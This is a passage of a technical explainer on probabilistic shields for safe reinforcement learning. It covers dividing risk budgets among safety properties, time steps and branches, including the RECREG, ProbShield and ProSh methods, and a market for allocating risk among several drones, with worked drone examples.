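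Multi-strategies can also choose the set of allowed actions at random, which sometimes makes them more permissive. In the robot example with a limit of five moves on average, the best deterministic multi-strategy has a penalty of 1 because it blocks one direction. A randomised one that allows both directions in that state 30% of the time has a penalty of 0.7. In the experiments, the benefit of randomising ranged from none for the investor to a reduction in penalty from 2 to 0.38 for a sensor network. Most of these runs reached the five-minute time limit, so better solutions may exist. Allowing finer probabilities made some results worse because the programs became larger. The sensor network's penalty rose from 0.38 with steps of 1/100 to 1.9 with steps of 1/200.

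### Extending the program to several properties

Dräger and colleagues optimise permissiveness for one property at a time. For n properties, the program needs a separate set of risk variables x_i for each property i, while the variables y stay the same for all of them. The limit on x(s_0) becomes

x_1(s_0) + … + x_n(s_0) ≤ Δ.

The solver then chooses the allowed actions and the budgets together, because x_i(s_0) is the budget of property i (own derivation). Sharing the variables y also solves two earlier problems, because every state keeps at least one jointly allowed action and an action such as c counts once, however many properties make it risky. The number of integer variables doesn't grow with the number of properties, as long as the states stay the same.

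However, this program needs a model that tracks all the properties at once. With such a model, the designer could instead merge the bad states and limit the joint risk directly, which is never more restrictive and is often less so. The program with separate variables is therefore mainly useful when the component shields have to keep working after the first violation, or when the operator also wants a limit on each risk.

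If the joint model is too large, the designer can use separate variables y_i in a small model for each property and link the models only through the limit on the total risk. Every shield must then allow the action of the common fallback, and each small model must contain the information on which the fallback depends. Because no small model represents the joint state, the designer can't count the actions that all the shields allow, and may use some of the tolerance to allow an action that another shield blocks anyway (own derivation).

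### Equal, weighted, greedy and optimised division

An integer program isn't always necessary. Suppose the designer has a table of the actions that each shield allows at each budget, and no two shields block the same action. In the example with shields A and B, let A's second action be worth 1.3 and every other action 1. Four ways of dividing the tolerance give the following results (own calculation):

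| Division | Budget of A | Budget of B | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2 |
| Weighted by the value of each shield's actions | 1.6% | 1.4% | 2 |
| Greedy | 0.5% | 1.8% | 3 |
| Optimised | 2.4% | 0.4% | 3.3 |

Equal division needs no information, but it can be impossible, as it is for the drone. Giving each property the fallback's risk plus an equal share of the remaining tolerance is always possible. This gives the drone a collision budget of about 1.47%, which isn't enough to allow the gap on every flight.

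Weights let the designer favour important properties, but they don't take into account where the steps are. To open the gap on every flight, the collision shield needs a weight of about 94%, which gives it 0.75 of the 0.8 percentage points that remain after the fallback. With any smaller weight, the gap stays closed on some or all flights.

Greedy division takes the steps into account. It starts with the risks of the fallback and repeatedly takes the step with the highest value per unit of risk among those that still fit within the tolerance. For A and B, it first allows the two low-risk actions, which uses 0.9%. B's second action then adds 1 / 1.4 ≈ 0.71 in value per percentage point of risk, and A's adds 1.3 / 1.9 ≈ 0.68. The greedy method picks B's, which leaves only 0.7%, too little for A's more valuable action. It can also miss an action like c, because no single budget increase is enough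 to allow it.

When the gains are additive, the designer can find the best division exactly by treating one property after another. Let g_i(e) be the value of what shield i allows with budget e, and let B(i, r) be the highest value that the first i shields can achieve with a total budget r. Then

B(i, r) = max over e ≤ r of [g_i(e) + B(i − 1, r − e)], with B(0, r) = 0,

where e must also be at least F_i. With ten properties and a tolerance of 3% in units of 0.01%, this takes fewer than half a million comparisons. Rounding every required budget up to the next unit keeps the result safe. If several shields block the same actions, the designer can test combinations of budgets directly. Three shields with ten possible budgets each have only 1,000 combinations, but ten such shields have ten billion (own calculations).

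### A loop that uses up the slack

All these methods keep the sum of the budgets within the tolerance, although the true joint risk may be much lower. The designer can measure that risk and let the shields allow more until it reaches the tolerance. For shields that filter actions by state, the loop works as follows (own construction):

1. Divide the tolerance and build the component shields with a common fallback.
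2. Compute R, the highest probability with which any policy that all the shields allow breaks at least one property. The recursion is the one for the minimal joint risk, but with the maximum over the jointly allowed actions.
3. If R is below Δ, let the shields allow one more action, enlarge their budgets accordingly, and compute R again.
4. Keep the change if R is at most Δ. Otherwise, undo it and try another.
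5. Stop when none of the remaining actions fits.

Once the budgets add up to more than Δ, the guarantee comes from R instead of the union bound. Suppose the shields always allow both of the drone's routes, with budgets of 1.95%, 0.1% and 0.9%. The designer also wants to allow a low pass over a roof, which adds 0.5 percentage points to the collision risk on either route. This would raise the collision budget to 2.45% and the sum of the three budgets to 3.45%, so a designer who relies on the sum would have to reject the low pass. But the total risk with the low pass is at most 2.95% for a flight through the gap and at most 2.7% for a flight around the buildings, so the loop accepts it.

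The loop still has to compute R after every change. If the designer instead adds the whole slack of 0.55 points to the collision budget, the shield might allow other risky moves on the way around the buildings, where the battery risk is higher. The total risk there could reach 3.5% (2.5% + 0.1% + 0.9%, own calculation), which exceeds the tolerance.

Computing R requires the joint model, which limits the use of the loop in the same way as the extended integer program. Simulations can't replace the calculation because they measure only the risk of the agent simulated. A different agent, or the same one after more training, may take risks that the simulated agent never took. The loop's result also depends on the order in which the designer tries the actions, as in Heck and colleagues' offline construction.

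It isn't clear whether anyone has published such a loop for several shields. The closest published method may be *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (2023), which divides a task into subtasks rather than safety properties. A high-level model turns the overall requirement, such as reaching a target with a probability of at least 0.95, into a minimum probability of success for each subtask. If the trained policies can't meet these minimums, the method uses the shortfalls to compute new minimums and continues training. Unlike the loop above, which enlarges budgets that are too cautious, this method corrects requirements that are too ambitious.

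Some published shields divide an explicit risk budget across time steps or states rather than among safety properties. *RECREG* (2026) gives each time step a budget and uses the union bound to prove that the shielded policy is safe if the budgets add up to at most the tolerance. *ProSh* (2025) attaches a budget to each state and passes it on to the successor states. Both divide the budget for a single safety requirement, so a designer with several properties would still have to choose a budget for each.

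### Training the components before combining them

The designer could also avoid setting budgets in advance. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023), train each component to be as reliable as they can prove, and only then check whether the combination meets the required threshold. Their algorithm, CLAPS, divides a task into a graph of regions. Each edge stands for a subtask of reaching the next region while avoiding an unsafe one. The algorithm then works through the graph from the start:

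1. For each edge, it uses binary search to find the highest probability of success for which it can train a neural network policy together with a proof.
2. It multiplies this probability by the bound for the region where the edge begins. If several edges lead to a region, it keeps the highest product.
3. It doesn't train policies for edges that begin in a region whose bound is already below the threshold.
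4. It accepts the combined policy if the bound for the final region meets the threshold.

The proof for an edge is a reach-avoid supermartingale, a function that assigns a number to every state. This number is never negative, is at most 1 in the starting region, and is at least λ in the unsafe region, where λ > 1. Outside the target, its expected value falls with every step as long as it is at most λ. Such a number climbs from 1 to λ with probability at most 1/λ, so the policy succeeds with probability at least 1 − 1/λ.

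Žikelić and colleagues improve this bound. The number can rise only by a limited amount per step, so the system needs at least some number N of steps to reach the unsafe region. If the expected value shrinks by a factor γ at each step, the probability of success is at least

1 − γ^N / λ.

In the paper's example with γ = 0.99 and λ = 100, the guarantee rises from 99% to about 99.87%. A better bound for each edge helps because the losses accumulate along the path.

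CLAPS was tested on a robot that moves through nine rooms under random disturbances. A single policy for the whole journey occasionally hit a wall, and its verification failed. The algorithm found proofs for nine subtasks, with guaranteed probabilities between 57.7% and 75.1%. The best path to the target used three of them, with 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, and had an overall guarantee of 33.0%. This is a lower bound, and none of the simulated journeys shown in the paper reached an unsafe area. However, a tolerance of 3% requires an overall guarantee of 97%, so each of three equally reliable subtasks would need about 99% (own calculation).

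Although the product formula can fail for shields, multiplying the probabilities is valid here because the subtasks follow one another and the proof for each edge holds from every state in its starting region, however the robot got there. Adding the three failure probabilities instead would guarantee only an 8.3% chance of success (own calculation).

CLAPS doesn't set subtask requirements that the learner can't meet, but if the final bound is above the threshold, the algorithm doesn't use the surplus to give any component more choice. The drone's shields would also need more than a final check, because they all act on the same decision and can block actions that the others allow.

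## Can unspent risk be moved while the system runs?

So far, the drone's budgets have stayed fixed from take-off to landing. Halfway through a flight, however, the drone may have passed the closed zone or flown more carefully than its budgets required, leaving some risk unused. The agent can carry forward a risk that it chose not to take and use it elsewhere, but it cannot reuse a risk that it took and survived.

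### Surviving a risk doesn't refund it

Suppose the tolerance is 2% and the first step has a 1% risk. If the drone survives that step and then takes a further risk r, its total risk is 0.01 + 0.99 · r. To keep the total within 2%, the agent needs

r ≤ 0.01 / 0.99 ≈ 1.01%.

This conditional budget is slightly more than 1% because only 99% of flights get far enough to use it. In general, an action with an immediate risk of r turns a budget of q into (q − r) / (1 − r) on the runs that survive (own derivation).

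If the system has taken a 1% risk without a violation, restoring the full 2% tolerance would bring the total risk to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 2.98%, which exceeds the tolerance. Barbosa and Löfberg's predictive controller renews its tolerance in this way with every plan.

When the tolerance is small, conditioning on survival gains very little. If the drone divides 3% equally over 20 steps, each step can have a risk of 0.152% instead of 0.150% (own calculation). Avoiding a risk leaves much more tolerance for later steps. If the agent takes a risk-free first step instead of the one with a 1% risk, it still has the full 2% for the rest of the flight.

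### Budgets for different branches

Suppose a fair coin toss leads to one of two branches, and the agent takes no risk before the toss. With budgets q1 and q2 for the branches, the total risk is at most 0.5 · q1 + 0.5 · q2. For a tolerance of 2%, the possibilities include the following (own calculation):

| Budget after heads | Budget after tails | When the agent decides | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
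| 2% | 2% | At any time | 2% |
| 4% | 0% | Before the toss | 2% |
| 4% | 4% | After the toss | 4% |

In the last row, the agent reasons after the toss that the other branch didn't happen, so that branch's share of the risk is free to use. It would reason the same way after either outcome, so it spends the share twice. It may spend 4% after heads only if it committed before the toss to spending nothing after tails.

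One condition covers both survival and branches. If q is the current budget and q(s′) is the budget in the next state s′, then

Σ P(s, a, s′) · q(s′) ≤ q,

where q(s′) = 1 if the run has broken the property. The expected next budget must not exceed the current one. For the risky first step, the condition is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 · q′ ≤ 0.02, which again gives 1.01%.

### Changing a shield in the middle of a run

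The optimistic shield makes the same mistake as the agent after the coin toss, because it adds up incurred risk only along the current run. Heck and colleagues point out that even a safe shield can become unsafe if the designer extends it at every step.

Their five-state model illustrates this with a threshold of 0.5 (own illustration). The initial shield permits only the safest actions. If a run reaches s1 and the agent proposes the risky action, the designer switches to a shield that allows it in s1 but not in s2, because that shield's worst-case violation probability is 0.5. If the run reaches s2 instead, the designer allows the risky action there by the same calculation. Every run therefore ends in the bad state, even though each shield satisfies the threshold.

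The online construction of Heck and colleagues avoids the problem by updating the shield only between episodes, so each episode runs under one fixed shield that meets the threshold. Once the construction has allowed the risky action in s1, it rejects the one in s2.

The same applies to an operator who raises the collision budget during a flight because the weather is calm. The higher budget is sound only if the operator set a rule for it before take-off, such as 2.5% in calm weather and 1.5% otherwise, and the average of the two stays within the collision budget.

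### A budget for every time step

The simplest rule gives every time step its own budget. In *RECREG*, the agent has a task policy for earning reward and a backup policy for avoiding violations. At step t, the shield computes the probability of a violation if the agent takes the proposed action now and follows the backup policy afterwards. If this probability is below the step's budget ε_t, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, the backup policy acts for that step.

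The paper's safety theorem has two conditions:

1. From the start, the backup policy alone has a violation probability below the tolerance ε.
2. The step budgets add up to at most ε.

The theorem states that the shielded agent then has a violation probability of at most ε, whatever the task policy does. In the proof, t is the last step at which the task policy acts. From there, the backup policy finishes the run with a risk below ε_t. The union bound is meant to limit the risk before t to the sum of the earlier budgets.

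However, the proof leaves out any risk that the backup policy takes before the first task action. Suppose the tolerance is 10% and each of two steps has a budget of 5%. The backup policy's first action fails with probability 9%, and its later actions carry no risk. At the first step, the shield blocks the agent's proposal, so the backup policy acts. At the second step, the agent proposes an action with a 4% risk, and the shield allows it. Both conditions hold, but the total risk is 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.04 = 12.6% (own calculation).

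A small correction repairs the theorem. If F is the violation probability of the backup policy from the start, the shielded agent's violation probability is at most

F + Σ ε_t (own derivation).

To see this, we can sort the violating runs by the last task action before the violation. Those with no task action have a total probability of at most F, and those whose last task action came at step t have a total probability of at most ε_t. The original theorem therefore holds when the backup policy has no risk. Otherwise, the step budgets should add up to at most ε − F.

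### What step budgets cost

*RECREG* calls an equal budget of ε/T for each of T steps typically too conservative. The main reason is that each step's budget has to cover the entire risk of the remaining run under the backup policy, so the shield counts the same future risk again at every step. The drone's collision risk at take-off is at least 1.2%, so a step budget of 0.15% blocks every action the agent proposes. The agent gets control only when the risk of the remaining flight is below 0.15%. A shield that limits how much each action adds to the minimal risk doesn't count the unavoidable part repeatedly.

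Longer runs make the step budgets smaller. For runs without a time limit, *RECREG* suggests the series

ε_t = 6ε / (π² · (t + 1)²), with t = 0, 1, 2, …,

which adds up to ε. The table shows the budgets for a tolerance of 3% (own calculation).

| Step | Equal, 20 steps | Equal, 1,000 steps | Series |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.15% | 0.003% | 1.82% |
| Second | 0.15% | 0.003% | 0.46% |
| Tenth | 0.15% | 0.003% | 0.018% |
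| Twentieth | 0.15% | 0.003% | 0.0046% |
| Thousandth | – | 0.003% | 0.0000018% |

The series gives the first step about 61% of the tolerance, whether or not the agent has any use for risk at that point.

Smaller budgets also require more data if the shield has to learn the transition probabilities. In the paper's theorem for learned models, the required number of visits to each state and action grows with 1/ε′², where the permitted error ε′ must be below the step's budget. Dividing the same tolerance equally among ten times as many steps therefore requires about 100 times as many visits. The theorem's confidence also falls by 2δ with every step, so with δ = 0.1% it reaches zero after 500 steps (own calculations).

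### A running budget that ignores the branches

*RECREG* also describes a less cautious rule that keeps one running budget. After each step, the shield subtracts only the immediate risk of a violation and conditions on survival, which avoids counting future risk twice. But these budgets need not add up to ε, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

The rule can in fact exceed the tolerance because it gives every possible next state the same budget. Suppose the drone has a collision budget of 2% and proposes to fly through the gap. The risk is 1.95%, so the shield allows it. Entering the gap causes no immediate collision, and the budget stays at 2%. On the 5% of flights with a gust, the risk is then at least 20%. On the others, the agent may use the full 2% instead of the 1% that careful flight needs. The total collision risk can reach

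0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.9% (own calculation).

A sound budget must allow a 20% risk in the branch with the gust. This uses one percentage point of the 2%, so the risk in the branch without the gust can be at most 1% / 0.95, or about 1.05%.

### Storing the budget in the state

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the agent divide its budget among the branches explicitly. Their shield, which *RECREG* calls ProbShield, works on pairs (s, q) of a state and a remaining budget. A run starts with the full tolerance p. At each step, the agent chooses an action, possibly at random, and announces a budget q(s′) for every possible next state. The shield imposes two conditions:

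- Each budget q(s′) must be at least β(s′), an upper bound on the minimal violation probability from s′.
- The expected next budget must be at most q.

For the gap, the agent could announce 20% for the branch with a gust and 1.05% for the other. For the route around the buildings, it could keep 2% in every next state. If the agent randomises, it never needs to mix more than two actions, because every permitted choice is an average of mixtures of at most two.

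The safety proof is by induction on the number of steps. Let w(s, q, n) be the probability of a violation within n steps from state s with budget q. In a safe state with no steps left, w is 0, which is at most q. Suppose w is at most the budget in every state with n steps left. Then with n + 1 steps left, w is at most the expected next budget, which is at most q. A run that starts with budget p therefore violates the property with probability at most p, both during and after training.

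The shield always leaves the agent at least one action. The function β must be such that, for some action, its expected value afterwards is no higher than its current value, so that action with the smallest permitted budgets always fits within the current budget. Ordinary value iteration starts from zero and approaches the minimal risk from below, so stopping it early can leave β too low to be safe. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead use interval iteration, which also computes an upper bound. The drone example doesn't have this problem because the recursion for V gives exact values for its 20 steps.

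The shield also preserves the best achievable reward if β is exact. A policy that meets the tolerance can assign each next state the probability that the policy will cause a violation from that state. These probabilities satisfy both conditions, so the shield allows the policy.

This doesn't contradict the theorem that no shield can have both strong safety and strong permissiveness, because here the agent has to announce what it would do in the other branch. In the five-state model, it can assign a budget of 1 to s1 and 0 to s2, or any other pair with an average of 0.5. Each pair corresponds to one saturated shield, so the agent chooses during training which one to use (own derivation).

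### How well ProbShield works

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, in six environments. The smallest had 81 states, and the largest, a Pac-Man game, had more than 100,000 safety-relevant states even with the coins left out of the model. The tolerances ranged from 0.1% to 5%, and the longest episodes had 1,000 steps.

The shielded agent stayed within its tolerance throughout training in every environment. In the four grid worlds other than Pac-Man, it reached the highest possible reward or came close. It usually learned slightly more slowly than unshielded PPO, and much more slowly in two tasks where the shortest route passed lava and the agent had to find a safer one. Two standard methods for learning under constraints also kept to the limits but failed to optimise the reward in every environment. One of them, CPO, did find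 the best policy in two environments when the tolerance was 50%, though more slowly than the shielded agent.

These guarantees require the designer to know the transition probabilities that matter for safety. The agent must also learn how to divide the budget, which adds one number per possible next state to its choices. *RECREG* compares ProbShield with its own shield in four tasks, using the exact model for both:

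| Task | Tolerance | Reward with RECREG | Reward with ProbShield | Violations with RECREG | Violations with ProbShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 4% | −21.4 | −26.0 | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| Bridge crossing | 5% | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0% | 2.2% |
| Colour bomb | 1% | 26.3 | 19.0 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Small Pac-Man | 1% | 0.995 | 0.966 | 0.3% | 0.7% |

In two cases, the measured violations exceed the tolerance, but by no more than the reported spread. RECREG earned more in every task, although only ProbShield is proven to keep the best policy within the tolerance available. The paper attributes the difference to ProbShield's larger set of choices, which makes the best policy harder to find. A rule that divides the budget well without learning may therefore be more useful to a designer than full freedom over how to divide it.

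### Budgets under uncertain probabilities

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to models where the designer knows only a range for each transition probability. The only change to the budget rule is that the expected next budget must be at most q for every combination of probabilities in the ranges. Any policy within the shield then meets the tolerance for all these combinations.

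The 2026 paper also limits the loss of reward when β isn't exact. Let η be the largest error in β, and let m be the tolerance minus β at the start. If the total reward of a run always lies between −B and B, the loss is at most

2B · η / (η + m).

With a tolerance of 3%, a starting value of 1.2% and an error of 0.01 percentage points, this is about 1.1% of B (own calculation). If β was computed on a simplified model, the theorem also requires each history in that model to match only one possible history of the real system.

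Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimated the ranges from between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action, choosing them so that, with 95% confidence, every range contained the true probability. In the experiments, the robust shields met the required safety level. They earned less reward with few samples, and in a slippery version of Pac-Man the ranges were then too wide for any shield to meet the tolerance. As the samples increased, the rewards approached those of a shield with the exact model. A shield that treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities often earned more, but it frequently missed the required safety level with small and medium samples.

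The evidence for the bound is its proof, because the tests ran too few episodes to confirm small tolerances. Each test measured safety over 15 episodes, repeated with three random seeds. An agent that fails in 3% of episodes would complete 15 without a failure about 63% of the time (own calculation).

The method needs many samples when dangerous events are rare. Suppose a model has 1,000 ranges, and an action that might cause a crash never does so in the samples. After 1,000 samples, the shield still has to allow for a crash probability of up to 1.05%. After 20,000 samples, this falls to 0.053%, which over 20 steps can still use about a third of the drone's 3% tolerance (own calculation). The 95% confidence is separate from the tolerance, because if one of the ranges is wrong, the bound may fail on every flight.

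The worst-case rule resembles a game against an opponent who chooses the probabilities. The paper nevertheless leaves shields for stochastic games to future work.

### When the budget limits a cost

Some shields with a running budget, such as *ProSh*, limit an expected discounted cost rather than the violation probability. A cost at step t is multiplied by γ^t, for some γ below 1. If a violation costs 1 and γ = 0.99, a violation at step 200 counts only 0.13, so a limit of 1% on the discounted cost would permit about 7.5% of runs to fail at that step. For the drone, a limit of 3% could permit a violation probability of almost 3.7% if all violations came at step 20 (own calculations).

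The reason for using costs is that *ProSh* needs no model. A neural network, called the critic, estimates the lowest future cost after each action. If its largest error is Δ, the expected discounted cost stays below

starting budget + 2Δ / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.1, the second term is 20 (own calculation). The paper's experiments used cost limits of 5 and 10, so the guarantee is useful only with a very accurate critic.

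*ProSh* proves that the best policy remains available only in deterministic environments. This is because it divides the budget after a random event by giving every next state its estimated minimum plus the same surplus (own derivation). In the coin-toss example, both branches would get 2%, and the agent could never choose 4% for one and 0% for the other. The paper suggests learning where risk is most worthwhile and using this to guide the division.

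In six simulated robot tasks, ProSh mostly kept costs within the limits. It stayed below the limit throughout training in two running tasks, and after a short initial phase in two tasks where a robot had to circle inside a boundary. In two navigation tasks around hazards, the average cost was below the limit, but the spread between runs extended above it. In the navigation tasks, ProSh got less reward than CPO and FOCOPS, which were less safe, while PPO-Saute, which was safer, got almost none.

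A shield can also update its budget by subtracting the cost actually incurred. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that adapt to a new task from recent experience without further training. The shield makes actions less likely if their predicted future cost exceeds the remaining budget. After a short period of adaptation, the shield raised reward in four of five benchmarks, with the same or lower average cost in all five.

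This kind of accounting suits costs that build up gradually, such as fuel, but not rare violations. If a drone with a 2% budget takes a 1% risk and survives, it has incurred no cost, so its budget would still be 2% (own calculation). This is the refund that the first example ruled out. Kwon and colleagues treat their estimate as a soft signal rather than a certificate. The violations they report occurred mostly when the budget was close to zero, and a 3% risk budget would also be close to zero if a violation costs 1.

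### Moving budget from one property to another

RECREG, ProSh and the two shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues each carry a single budget, but they can cover several properties if the designer merges those properties into one. In the arcade game Seaquest, RECREG uses one five-state automaton for three requirements: a submarine must surface only with a rescued diver on board, never run out of oxygen, and never be hit. The budget then limits the joint risk, so there are no separate budgets to move risk between.

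If the drone keeps its component shields, each property i needs its own running budget q_i. A common fallback policy ensures that the shields don't block each other. Let F_i(s′) be the probability that the fallback breaks property i from state s′. The designer requires q_i(s′) ≥ F_i(s′) and can then choose between two rules (own derivation):

- **Separate budgets.** For every property, the expected next budget is at most the current one. Each property then keeps its own bound.
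- **A shared total.** Only the expected sum of the next budgets has to be at most the current sum. The agent may move budget from one property to another.

In both cases, the fallback's action always fits, because the expected value of F_i after that action equals its current value.

The shared total still guarantees the global tolerance. A broken property has a budget of 1, so the total is never below the number of properties already broken. The same induction as for ProbShield shows that the expected number of properties a run breaks is at most the total at take-off. The probability of breaking at least one is no higher than this expected number. But the separate bounds on each property no longer hold, because the agent may move most of the total to collisions.

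Suppose the drone starts with 1.4% for collisions, 0.6% for the zone and 1% for the battery. On half of all flights, a notice just after take-off announces that the zone will stay open, and those flights no longer need the zone's 0.6%. The designer has several options (own calculation):

| Use of the zone's budget | Total if the zone stays open | Total otherwise | Average total | Collision bound |
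|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 3.0% | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| Zone budget of 1.2% on the other flights | 2.4% | 3.6% | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| Extra collision budget on the same flights | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| Both | 3.0% | 3.6% | 3.3% | 1.7% |

Moving the budget to the other flights keeps every separate bound, but the designer has to decide to do this before the notice arrives. The designer can wait for the notice before moving the budget to collisions, because the total on that flight stays the same, but the collision bound is then 1.7% instead of 1.4%. Doing both uses the 0.6% twice and exceeds the tolerance.

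An operator who considers a collision much worse than a zone violation may not accept the higher collision risk. The designer can then add a second limit for collisions alone, for example 1.6%, with its own running budget. The agent may move risk to collisions only while both this budget and the shared total satisfy the expectation rule.

Shields can sometimes share a total budget without a joint model. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so each shield can calculate its own property's expected next budget in its own small model, provided that this budget depends only on what the model contains. It is then enough to check centrally that these expected budgets add up to no more than the current total. As with fixed budgets, the shields must record the executed action, and the small models must give the right probabilities (own derivation).

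## How can several agents share one risk tolerance?

A delivery company may fly many drones at once, each with its own planner. Suppose the company accepts a 2% probability that at least one drone fails during a mission. By the union bound, the team stays within this tolerance if each drone's failure probability is within its own risk budget and the budgets add up to at most 2%. A central planner could choose all the routes and budgets together, but its optimization problem would grow with each added drone, and it would need every drone's constraints and costs.

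### A market for risk

Ono and Williams (2010), in *Market-based Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems*, let the agents buy their budgets instead. The method, called MIRA, works as follows:

1. A coordinator announces a price p for each unit of risk.
2. Each agent finds the budget that minimises its own cost plus p times the budget, and reports this budget as its demand.
3. If the total demand is above the tolerance, the coordinator raises the price. If it is below, the coordinator lowers the price.
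4. The agents report again, until the total demand equals the tolerance.

The price only guides the calculation, and the agents don't pay it. Each agent exchanges only prices and demands with the coordinator, so it can keep its map and cost function private.

The method follows from the Lagrangian of the team's problem. Let J_i(e_i) be the lowest cost at which agent i can plan with budget e_i, and let Δ be the tolerance. The team has to minimise Σ J_i(e_i) subject to Σ e_i ≤ Δ. The Lagrangian is

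Σ J_i(e_i) + p · (Σ e_i − Δ) = Σ [J_i(e_i) + p · e_i] − p · Δ.

For a fixed price, the last term is constant and each bracket contains the budget of only one agent. Each agent can therefore minimise its own bracket without knowing the others. If the resulting budgets add up to exactly Δ, no other division is cheaper. Any other budgets e′_i give brackets that are at least as large, so

Σ J_i(e_i) ≤ Σ J_i(e′_i) + p · (Σ e′_i − Δ) ≤ Σ J_i(e′_i),

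where the last step holds because the budgets e′_i also have to stay within the tolerance (own derivation). At this price, one more unit of risk would save every agent the same amount, which is also the optimality condition for the budgets of a single planner.

If the agents demand less than Δ even at a price of zero, then zero is the right price. If they demand more than Δ at every price, no plan meets the tolerance.

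### An example with two drones

Suppose that caution costs drone 1 a delay of 9/e_1 minutes and drone 2 a delay of 1/e_2 minutes, with budgets in percentage points. At price p, a drone with delay w/e minimises w/e + p · e by choosing e = √(w/p). The coordinator starts with prices of 1 and 9 and then keeps halving the interval that contains the right price (own calculation):

| Price | Demand of drone 1 | Demand of drone 2 | Total |
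|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00% | 1.00% | 4.00% |
| 9 | 1.00% | 0.33% | 1.33% |
| 5 | 1.34% | 0.45% | 1.79% |
| 3 | 1.73% | 0.58% | 2.31% |
| 4 | 1.50% | 0.50% | 2.00% |

At a price of 4, the drones use exactly the 2% tolerance. Their total delay is 9/1.5 + 1/0.5 = 8 minutes, compared with 10 minutes if each drone has a budget of 1%. If the coordinator has to stop early, it should use the demands from a price that was too high. At a price of 5, the demands stay within the tolerance and give a delay of 8.9 minutes, but at a price of 3 they exceed the tolerance.

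### When the price converges

The search relies on demand falling as the price rises. Ono and Williams (2009), in *Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tâtonnement*, prove this when the planners have convex costs and constraints and the distribution of the disturbances has a single peak at its mean, as the normal distribution does. Under these conditions, J_i is convex. For example, averaging an agent's optimal plans for budgets of 1% and 3% gives a plan that is permitted with a budget of 2% and costs no more than the average of their costs.

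The traditional rule in economics changes the price in proportion to the excess demand. It converges if the steps are small enough, but it is slow, and the required step size is hard to know beforehand. Ono and Williams instead use Brent's method, a standard algorithm for finding where a function equals zero. The method combines interval halving with faster interpolation steps, and it converges as long as total demand is a continuous function of the price.

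Demand for risk can jump as the price changes if an agent has to choose between separate routes. Suppose two identical drones can each fly through their own gap with a risk of 1.95% and a cost of 10, or take a detour with a risk of 1.2% and a cost of 14. Below a price of about 5.33 per percentage point, both choose the gap and demand 3.9% in total. Above it, both choose the detour and demand 2.4%. With a tolerance of 3.5%, no price makes demand equal supply. The best solution sends one drone through its gap and the other on the detour, for a total of 3.15%, but the coordinator has to choose which drone takes which route (own example). Component shields have the same problem, because their permissiveness also rises in steps.

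### How well the market worked

Ono and Williams tested the method on a water tanker and a reconnaissance aircraft fighting a forest fire. Both benefit from flying low over the fire, but doing so is riskier. The mission fails if either aircraft is lost, and the tolerance for failure was 0.1%. The objective penalized altitude above the fire 100 times as heavily for the tanker as for the reconnaissance aircraft. The market allocated 99.2% of the tolerance to the tanker and 0.8% to the reconnaissance aircraft, and the tanker used almost all its share in the two time steps above the fire. The resulting objective value was within 0.01% of a central planner's.

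The main advantage was speed. The table gives the average computation time over ten runs with random constraints:

| Agents | Central planner | Market with proportional price steps | MIRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.9 s | 80.6 s | 6.4 s |
| 4 | 63.8 s | 540.5 s | 18.1 s |
| 8 | 318.5 s | 797.8 s | 37.5 s |

With eight agents, MIRA was about 8.5 times as fast as the central planner (own calculation). Its computation time still rises with team size because every round has to wait for the slowest agent. The times don't include communication delays, which would matter for drones with a poor radio link. Williams and Ono (2010) report in *Decentralized chance-constrained finite-horizon* that the coordinator typically uses less than 0.1% of the total computation time.

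### What fails when two agents can collide

Ono and Williams assume that no constraint links the agents. Each drone's probability of failure must depend only on its own plan, which isn't true if the drones can hit each other. The drones' failures don't have to be independent, because the union bound still holds if one storm may bring down both.

Adding the agents' failure rates can count the same accident twice. Suppose each of two drones hits a building on 0.5% of missions, they collide with each other on a further 0.4%, and no mission has more than one of these accidents. Each drone then fails on 0.9% of missions. The sum, 1.8%, is a valid upper bound, but the team fails on only 1.4% of missions. The designer can avoid the double counting by giving the collision its own budget, so that the budgets are 0.5%, 0.5% and 0.4% (own example). A team of ten drones would need 45 collision budgets,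 one for each pair.

Giving each agent a separate budget doesn't settle who is responsible for keeping to it. Even a drone that hovers in place can be hit by another. Unless each drone can assume something about how the other behaves, the lowest collision risk either can guarantee may be 100%.

The market also loses the property that made it work. Let u_1 and u_2 be the drones' plans, r_1 and r_2 their risks of hitting a building, and c their risk of colliding with each other. The Lagrangian is now

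J_1(u_1) + J_2(u_2) + p · (r_1(u_1) + r_2(u_2) + c(u_1, u_2) − Δ),

and the term c(u_1, u_2) can't be divided into one part for each drone. If each drone plans around the other's latest announced route, the plans may never settle. For example, two drones that have both announced the left-hand passage may both switch to the right-hand one, and in the next round both switch back. The risk that each reports then refers to a pair of routes that the team won't fly (own example).

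The designer can restore the separation by giving each drone its own corridor, with no overlap between them. The drones can collide only if at least one leaves its corridor, so

P(collision) ≤ P(drone 1 leaves its corridor) + P(drone 2 leaves its corridor).

Each drone counts leaving its corridor as a failure. If the risk of leaving depends only on the drone's own plan, the market works as before (own derivation). The drawback is that a drone uses up risk tolerance by leaving its corridor even when the other drone is far away.

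### Shields that rely on one another

A corridor is a promise that one agent makes and another relies on. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) build shields from such promises in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*. Like the classical shield, theirs are based on which outcomes are possible rather than how probable they are, so their guarantee is absolute.

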